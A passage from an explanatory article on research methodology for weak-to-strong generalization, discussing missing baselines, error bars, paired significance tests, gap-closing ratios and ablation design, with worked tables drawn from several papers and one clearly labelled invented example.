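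The preference tasks partly avoid this problem because the researchers measured success against the model before preference training. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o compared that model's replies with the trained model's, so a win rate above 50% for the trained model indicates an improvement. When supervisors that had learned about helpfulness judged harmlessness, naive training reached 61.38%, the plain ensemble 62.73% and RAVEN 64.04%. But the paper does not mention prompting the original model to be harmless, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

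### ConG and the untrained strong model

ConG starts with two versions of a small chat model, one before and one after alignment with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and here a separate reward model ranked the replies.

ConG then generates training replies by favouring words to which the aligned version assigns a higher probability than the unaligned version does. It first trains the strong model to imitate these replies, then uses DPO to train it to favour them over its own.

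The weak models had 3 billion parameters, and the strong ones were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table shows average win rates (%) on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both, a GPT-4 model judged each reply against one from a reference model.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Naive, on the unaligned weak model's replies | 23.4 | 14.1 |
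| Naive, on the aligned weak model's replies | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| WeakTeacher | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| ConG, first stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

WSPO (weak-to-strong preference optimisation) and WeakTeacher are earlier methods for aligning a strong model with the help of a weak one.

Three of the baselines left the strong model worse than no training, which makes ConG's advantage over them look larger. With Qwen, ConG scored 27.4 points above the confidence loss, 17.5 above the untrained model and 9.2 above WeakTeacher. A paper that reported only naive training on unaligned replies and the confidence loss as baselines could have claimed a gain of more than 27 points, though much of that gain would have come from the baselines harming the model.

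Comparing against the untrained model also shows side effects of training. On GSM8K, the untrained Qwen model scored 80.44%. Naive training reduced this to 75.28%, while ConG left it almost unchanged at 80.21%.

Some of the baselines may have been at a disadvantage. The paper describes its confidence-loss baseline as a variant of naive training but does not specify which weak model's replies it used. The baseline's scores are close to those from unaligned replies, which suggests that it may have used them. If so, it had less information than ConG, which learned from an aligned model that the baseline had no access to.

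WSPO normally uses replies from an external dataset. The researchers replaced these with the weak model's own replies so that every method had the same sources, and they acknowledge that this lowers WSPO's score. The change is defensible if every method must have equal information, but the 25.6% comes from a modified method and is poor evidence about the published one. Reporting results for both versions would have been more informative.

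The floor, reported in a different part of the results, is the aligned Qwen weak model's average of 37.8%. This is higher than the averages of both the untrained strong model and the naive student trained on the weak model's replies, so naive training failed to produce weak-to-strong generalisation here. The main results include no ceiling model, such as the 7-billion-parameter model after DPO on the same kind of ranked replies, so readers cannot calculate PGR.

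The most informative comparison is between naive training on aligned replies and ConG's first stage. Both train the strong model to imitate replies from the weak model and take about 11 GPU-hours with Qwen. They differ mainly in how the weak model generates the replies, and ConG's way of generating them raised the score by 12.1 points with Qwen and 9.5 with Llama. The training times exclude generating the replies, which requires running two versions of the weak model.

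### A control listed as an ablation

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to decide when to use weak labels. The classifier learns from correct labels in ARC, a set of school science questions. None of the paper's six baselines has these correct labels, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the correct labels.

The control that could do so is among the ablations. It trains one output of the strong model on the weak labels and another on the ARC labels, without using the classifier to choose between labels. The table compares it with the main results for the Qwen-1.8B supervisor.

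| Procedure | ARC labels | SciQ (%) | BoolQ (%) | CosmosQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | No | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Best alternative loss on each task | No | 89.60 | 83.33 | 82.95 |
| Training on both sets of labels | Yes | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| Selective method | Yes | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |

The selective method beat naive fine-tuning by 2.5 points on average, but training on both sets of labels without any selection gained 1.5 points. About 60% of the improvement may therefore come from the extra supervision. The method still beat this control on all three tasks, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. But on BoolQ it beat the best alternative loss, which used no ARC labels, by only 0.06 points. Picking the best loss separately for each task favours the baselines, but without repeated runs or error bars there is no reason to treat 0.06 points as a real difference.

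The researchers also had much of what they needed for a prompting baseline. To train the classifier, they had the strong model answer questions with a four-example prompt and checked which answers were correct. An appendix graphs the same model's few-shot accuracy on several tasks, including SciQ and CosmosQA, to compare the tasks' difficulty. The paper does not compare these scores with those of the trained students, and the graph may use a different question format, so it cannot serve as a prompting baseline by itself.

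### Missing error bars and small leads

Even RAVEN's paper reports error bars for only some of its results. Its appendix gives standard deviations for two of the five text-classification settings with distribution shift. In those two, RAVEN led the best alternative by 1.19 and 2.36 points. No standard deviations were found for the other three, where error bars matter most because the leads were only 0.36, 0.20 and 0.16 points.

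A ± sign can also be ambiguous. In the ConG paper, the untrained Qwen model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 30.2 ± 1.5%. The benchmark has about 805 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 1.6 points at this win rate. So although the caption of another results table calls the ± values standard deviations, they probably measure uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If so, they leave out the variation between training runs. The large differences between methods would probably remain if training were repeated, but the 0.7-point gain from naive training on aligned replies might not.

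*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) shows how a small test set can affect a headline result. It reports scores for the same models on 500 mathematics problems and then on a larger set, MATH5000.

| | 500 problems | MATH5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (%) | 11.40 | 9.34 |
| Student (%) | 21.20 | 19.96 |
| Strong ceiling (%) | 19.60 | 20.12 |
| PGR (%) | 119.51 | 98.52 |

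On 500 problems, the student appeared to beat the ceiling model by 1.6 points, but each score had a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the lead disappeared on the larger set. The paper attributes the lower PGR to the supervisor's lower score, but this explains little of the fall. Using the supervisor's lower score of 9.34% in the 500-problem calculation only reduces PGR to about 116%. The rest of the fall comes from changes in the student's and ceiling model's scores, which left the ceiling model ahead of the student.

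The smaller test set gave a reasonable idea of how well the method worked, since both PGRs are close to 100%, but it could not support a claim that the student outperformed a model trained on correct labels.

### What happens when someone adds the simple baseline

To find out how much missing baselines matter, researchers have to go back to published methods and run the baselines themselves. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) did this for 36 prediction tasks from studies in major scientific journals, each with a published deep-learning result. Claude Opus 5 built a simple model for each task. The researchers repeated this five times and combined the runs that produced valid scores.

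They measured how close each simple model came to the published one, relative to a trivial predictor. With higher scores being better, this amounts to

(simple model − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

The ratio is calculated like PGR, with the trivial predictor as the floor and the published deep-learning model as the ceiling. The median was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%, so the simple models fell well short on some tasks. They matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks.

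The paper also cites re-evaluations of clinical prediction models that found missing or poorly tuned baselines had exaggerated the value of new methods. It cites another comparison in which none of seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, outperformed simple baselines.

None of these studies involved weak supervision, so the figure of a third of 36 tasks does not estimate how many weak-to-strong methods would lose to a simple baseline. An AI system in 2026 may also know techniques that were unavailable to the original researchers. Still, the results show that peer review at major journals does not guarantee an adequate baseline. They also suggest that building one afterwards is becoming much easier, since a single attempt by a model was often enough.

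The closest equivalent in weak-to-strong research is EleutherAI's replication, but the team mostly tested its own variations. A direct equivalent would rerun a set of published methods on common tasks and give naive fine-tuning, the confidence loss and prompting as much tuning as each method received.

### Why comparisons go missing

The best-supported explanation is that papers reuse the baselines of earlier papers. Burns and colleagues introduced naive fine-tuning and the confidence loss together and released code. The selective method paper built on that code and its default settings, and the RAVEN paper used the original implementation of the confidence loss. Later papers add the methods published since, so their lists of baselines are long, but nearly all of those baselines train on weak labels.

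A related explanation is that researchers count only other weak-to-strong methods as fair competitors. The ConG paper explicitly requires strong models to be supervised by the weak model "for fairness". This rule is sensible for deciding which method makes the best use of weak labels, but it excludes label-free methods, so the comparison cannot show that the weak labels were unnecessary.

Limited computing power explains some omissions better than others. The RAVEN paper reused supervisors across its ensembles to save compute. Tuning each baseline took one to two days for text classification and about five days for DPO, on eight high-end GPUs. Many groups would therefore struggle to add a tuned label-free method or several more seeds.

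Prompting takes much less compute because it requires no training. In some cases, the prompted model is already part of the method. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* trains a "prototype" for each image category, starting from CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. Before training, these prototypes are CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Scoring it requires one pass through the test set, so compute would be a weak reason to leave it out.

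These three papers all used strong models with downloadable weights, so the researchers could have prompted the models, changed the loss or repeated the training. Restricted access therefore does not explain the missing comparisons, although it can prevent them in other work. Somerstep and colleagues, for example, could not change the loss function for GPT-4o-mini.

Some researchers may leave out prompting because, like Burns and colleagues, they worry that pretraining on similar tasks makes prompting a misleading guide to future models, though none of the three papers appears to give this reason. Researchers may also avoid baselines that might beat their method. Both explanations are conjecture, and the ConG results count slightly against the second, because they include an untrained model that beat several of the other baselines and made ConG's advantage look smaller.

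## Reporting what a method's complexity adds

A paper can run all the right baselines and still make it hard to see what its method adds. It may put the most informative comparison among the ablations, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* did with its control that used extra correct labels, or its abstract may give the gain over naive fine-tuning when a better baseline scored much closer to the method. A single table that lists every procedure from simplest to most complex, with its score and the resources it used, prevents most of these problems.

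### A recommended results table

Weak-to-strong research appears to have no standard results table, so this layout is a recommendation. The numbers are invented.

| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | PGR | Labels and other information | Training runs | Settings tried | GPU-hours: final (with tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (floor) | 60 | 0 | 10,000 correct | 1 | 1 | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Zero-shot prompt | 72 | 0.60 | None | 0 | 5 | 0.1 (0.5) |
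| Naive fine-tuning, default settings | 70 | 0.50 | 10,000 weak | 1 | 1 | 2 (2) |
| Naive fine-tuning, tuned | 74 | 0.70 | 10,000 weak | 1 | 20 | 2 (40) |
| Confidence loss | 75 | 0.75 | 10,000 weak, class balance | 1 | 20 | 2 (40) |
| New method | 77 | 0.85 | 10,000 weak, class balance | 4 | 20 | 8 (160) |
| Strong ceiling | 80 | 1 | 10,000 correct | 1 | 20 | 2 (40) |

"Training runs" is the number of models trained to produce one final student. It excludes repeats with other seeds, whose number can go in the caption.

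Every table should include the floor, the ceiling, the zero-shot prompt and both versions of naive fine-tuning. The default version shows what a user gets with no effort, and the tuned one shows how much tuning alone adds. Here it adds 4 points, twice the new method's lead over the confidence loss. If the strong model cannot take instructions, as with DINO, the paper can leave out the zero-shot row and say why. Which other rows to include depends on the task or the method.

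| Additional row | When to include it |
|---|---|
| Confidence loss | The task is classification with few classes |
| Few-shot prompt with weak labels | The strong model can learn from examples in its prompt |
| Label-free student | The method uses the strong model's own answers, or a prompt scores close to the method |
| Ensemble of naive students | The method combines several students |
| Strong model trained on a few correct labels | The method uses any correct labels |
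| Bootstrapping | The method uses intermediate models, or naive fine-tuning fails across a wide gap |

A reported count of the settings tried needs some supporting detail. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, asks evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to document what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance is about testing existing models, but a similar log in an appendix would show how researchers chose a training method's final settings.

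Such choices can decide a close comparison. The narrow lead of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* on BoolQ depended on which dataset the researchers used to train the classifier. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the method scored 83.39% with ARC, compared with 83.33% for the best simple loss, but 83.20% with CosmosQA and 82.99% with Winogrande. Readers can see this because the paper reports all three results.

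### The gain over the best simple baseline

Let b be the score of the best simple baseline, m the method's score and c the ceiling. The method's gain is m − b, and the share of the remaining gap that it closes is

(m − b) / (c − b)

Readers can also calculate this from PGRs, provided that both procedures have the same floor w and ceiling c. The difference between the two PGRs is (m − b) / (c − w), and 1 minus the baseline's PGR is (c − b) / (c − w). Dividing the first by the second cancels c − w, so

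share of remaining gap closed = (PGR of m − PGR of b) / (1 − PGR of b)

In the invented table, PGR rises from 0.50 with default naive fine-tuning to 0.85 with the new method, a gain of 7 accuracy points. But the confidence loss already accounts for 5 of those points. The new method adds the other 2, which is 0.4 of the 5 points remaining between the confidence loss and the strong ceiling. Calculating this share from the PGRs gives the same result, (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.4. As with PGR, papers should report the points as well as the share.

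The next table applies the formula to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR of naive fine-tuning (%) | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| PGR of the best simple loss on that dataset (%) | 60.4 | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| PGR of the selective method (%) | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |
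| Share closed beyond the best loss on that dataset (%) | 26 | 1 | 13 |
| Share closed beyond the loss that did best on the other two datasets (%) | 30 | 12 | 26 |

On BoolQ, the method more than doubled the PGR of naive fine-tuning but closed only 1% of the gap left by the best simple loss. That comparison is slightly unfair to the method because it uses a different simple loss for each dataset, chosen with the test scores already known. When the loss is chosen using only the other two datasets, as in the last row, the method looks better on all three.

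Researchers should choose b in a similar way, on development tasks with known answers. If they choose it by test score, they partly select for luck, as with the best of several prompts, and an inflated b can hide a small gain. Choosing b in advance also stops researchers from picking a weak baseline after seeing the results. The other baselines stay in the table, so readers can see whether any did better on the test.

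The share becomes unstable as the baseline approaches the ceiling, for the same reason that PGR does when the gap is small. If b is 79, m is 79.5 and c is 80, the share is 0.5. Measuring the ceiling 0.3 points lower would raise the share to 0.71, and measuring it 0.3 points higher would reduce it to 0.38. In the main example, the same errors would move the share only between 0.43 and 0.38. Since c − b is smaller than c − w whenever the baseline beats the floor, the share becomes unreliable sooner than PGR. Once c − b is within two or three standard errors of zero, only the gain in points is useful.

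### Testing a two-point lead

Whether the 2 points are distinguishable from chance depends on how often the two models disagree. Suppose the test has 1,000 items:

| | Confidence loss correct | Confidence loss wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method correct | 730 | 40 |
| New method wrong | 20 | 210 |

If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√[(0.77 × 0.23 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 1,000] ≈ 0.019

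or 1.9 points, so a 2-point lead would be unremarkable. But the models give equally good answers on 940 items, and only the other 60 affect the difference. The paired standard error is

√[(0.060 − 0.020²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 points, which puts the lead about 2.6 standard errors from zero. An exact test gives a similar result: if each of the 60 items were equally likely to favour either model, a split of 40 to 20 or more uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

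*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing the difference between two models (here +2.0 points), its standard error (0.8), a 95% confidence interval (+0.5 to +3.5) and the correlation between the models' question-level scores (0.84). When a paper gives only accuracies, readers can use the rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, on many tests, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For an accuracy of 77% on 1,000 items, that is 1.3 points. The rule may overstate the error for two students that learned from the same weak labels, because they probably agree more than a typical pair of models does.

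By the same arithmetic, researchers would need about 1,170 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, if the models disagree on 6% of the items. They would need more than 7,000 if their analysis ignored the pairing. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, earlier research found many standard language test sets too small for the effects that papers claim. The library computes paired and clustered error bars using decades-old methods, so researchers have little practical reason to omit them.

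Groups of related items make the test less precise than it looks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports real evaluations in which accounting for such groups multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 1.1 on one reading-comprehension test and by 3 on another. If accounting for them doubled the paired standard error in the example, the lead would be about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

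Comparing several methods in one table also raises the chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, the rate fell to about 4%. He then compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

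The invented table has five ways of using the strong model without full correct labels, which make ten pairs. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.5%, so the new method's 1.3% would fail. A better approach is to name the comparison with b as the main test before looking at the results. That test needs no correction, and the researchers can treat the other pairs as exploratory or apply a correction to them.

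### Seeds and datasets

All of these standard errors concern two particular trained students. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. A paper about a training method makes a broader claim than either, because it implies that newly trained students would show the same advantage.

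The calculation therefore has to include variation between training runs. If the lead varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a lead measured from one run of each method has a total standard error of √(0.8² + 1.5²), or 1.7 points. With five seeds, the second term falls to 1.5² / 5 and the total standard error to about 1.0 points.

Seeds cannot replace the question-level test, though. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test would show no variation, yet another set of 100 questions could easily change either score by 5. The best analysis uses both sources, averaging each student's correctness on a question over the seeds and then comparing the methods question by question.

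Averaging can make a real difference easier to detect. The same paper compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one prediction per task, and 3.5 with predictions averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

Published error bars may leave out some of this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the 0.8 points here, the true error would be 1.3 to 1.9 points. The shortfall may be smaller in many weak-to-strong experiments, because some of the variation usually left out, such as variation between AI judges, does not arise when a classifier gives yes/no answers.

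Variation between datasets needs separate treatment, because adding seeds or questions on one dataset doesn't measure the gain on another. An average gain of 2 points over five datasets could come from 2 points on each, or from 14 points on one and a loss of 1 point on each of the others. Papers should list the gain or loss relative to b on every dataset, with a confidence interval for each.

Counting wins is a poor way to show what a method adds. In a fictional example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, one model trails another on two of three tests, but its lead on the third is the only statistically significant difference. In EleutherAI's results, the confidence loss won on 16 of 21 datasets, but there was only weak evidence of an average gain.

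EleutherAI's write-up is also a good model for reporting null results. It names the four datasets it excluded and explains that all three models scored almost perfectly on them. For the probes that did not help, it shows results for a range of settings and describes what happened at other network layers, so readers can see that one bad choice did not cause the failure.

A null result also needs a confidence interval. A finding of "no significant difference" rules out a large gain if the standard error is 0.5 points, but rules out very little if it is 3 points. Wen and colleagues report that their production trial gained 0.5 points, within the noise, but they do not say how large the noise was, so readers cannot tell whether the trial excluded a gain of 2 points.

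Wen and colleagues also point out that researchers usually publish only the methods that worked, whereas their agents recorded every failed attempt by default. A short list of abandoned variants would save other groups from repeating them and show how many ideas the successful one outperformed.

### Adding and removing components

If the new method's 2-point gain holds up in these tests, the next step is to find out which parts of the method produce it. Suppose the method adds two components to the confidence loss, one that relabels some training examples and one that filters out others. The same gain could arise in very different ways.

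| | Neither | Relabelling only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The components fix the same errors | 75 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Each component needs the other | 75 | 75 | 75 | 77 |

When the two components fix the same errors, adding them one at a time attributes the whole gain to whichever is added first. Removing either one from the full method doesn't change the score, so an ablation table would make both look useless. When each component needs the other to work, adding them one at a time attributes the whole gain to whichever is added last. Removing either one then lowers the score by 2 points, so the ablations seem to account for 4 points when the full gain is only 2.

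With two components, researchers can run all four combinations. Five components have 32 combinations, which is usually too many to run. A reasonable compromise is to add the components one by one, simplest first, and then remove each one separately from the full method, which takes ten versions in total.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has two main components, the classifier and a step that smooths weak labels by comparing similar questions. The table shows results with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, in percentage points.

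| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method's gain over naive fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.48 |
| Loss from removing the classifier | 0.74 | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| Loss from removing smoothing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Sum of the two losses | 1.11 | 1.39 | 3.22 |

On CosmosQA, the method without its classifier did no better than naive fine-tuning, so smoothing helped only when combined with the classifier. On SciQ and BoolQ, the performance losses from removing each component add up to only about half of the method's gain. The components' effects may overlap, or the extra correct labels may have helped even without either component.

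Interactions can also make part of a method harmful. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds several components to FlexMatch, an existing method for training image classifiers with few labels. It reports accuracy (%) for each seed:

| Version | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 42 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexMatch alone | 60.49 | 56.48 | 55.00 | 57.32 |
| Full method | 65.95 | 61.50 | 57.05 | 61.50 |
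| Without the score loss | 60.79 | 62.30 | 54.37 | 59.15 |
| Without correction | 57.81 | 56.32 | 50.25 | 54.79 |

Without its correction step, the method did 2.5 points worse than FlexMatch alone, so the remaining components were harmful by themselves. The evidence that the score loss helps is much weaker. Removing it reduced the mean by 2.35 points but improved the result with seed 2, and the differences across the three seeds give a standard error of about 1.7 points.

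Using the same seeds for every version makes small gains easier to measure. *Lightweight Transformer Framework for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a paper on outlining objects in images, adds components one at a time over three seeds with three runs each. The score rises from 72.3 to 73.1, 74.3 and 75.0. Individual scores have standard deviations of about 0.3, but the gains over the starting version have standard deviations of only about 0.1, because scores from the same seed tend to rise and fall together. Reporting both, as this paper does, is a good format for weak-to-strong studies too.

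Some components depend on an earlier one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* explains that without RAVEN's first stage, which uses only examples where the supervisors agree, the student may put too much weight on whichever supervisor happens to resemble its own untrained classifier. Adaptive weighting could therefore look useless or harmful if researchers tested it alone. The most informative results table would have rows for a plain ensemble, the ensemble with the first stage, adaptive weighting without the first stage, and the full method.

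### When a small gain still matters

Researchers may object that this kind of table undervalues new ideas. A method that uses four times as much compute as the confidence loss and gains 2 points is unattractive to use, but it could still reveal something about how strong models learn from weak labels.

A small gain on one pair of models does not show that an idea is unimportant. For example, a group that had tested the confidence loss only on EleutherAI's small models might have dropped it and missed the large gain that Burns and colleagues found with GPT-4.

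Researchers could claim scientific value for any method with a small gain, so that claim needs its own evidence. If they expect the advantage to grow with the gap between the supervisor and the student, they can test several pairs of models and report the trend. If they think the method stops students from copying errors, they can measure how often the student repeats its supervisor's mistakes. Both tests work best on the simplest version of the method that contains the new idea, because a gain from combining relabelling, filtering and an ensemble is hard to attribute to any one explanation.

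A method can also be valuable because it gets items right that other methods get wrong. In the example, the new method correctly answers 40 items that the confidence loss gets wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either method gives it would score 79%, but this would require knowing the answers. Two students trained with the confidence loss and different seeds would also disagree on some items. If one of them typically gets 40 items right that the other gets wrong, the new method's different answers are no evidence that it draws out different knowledge.
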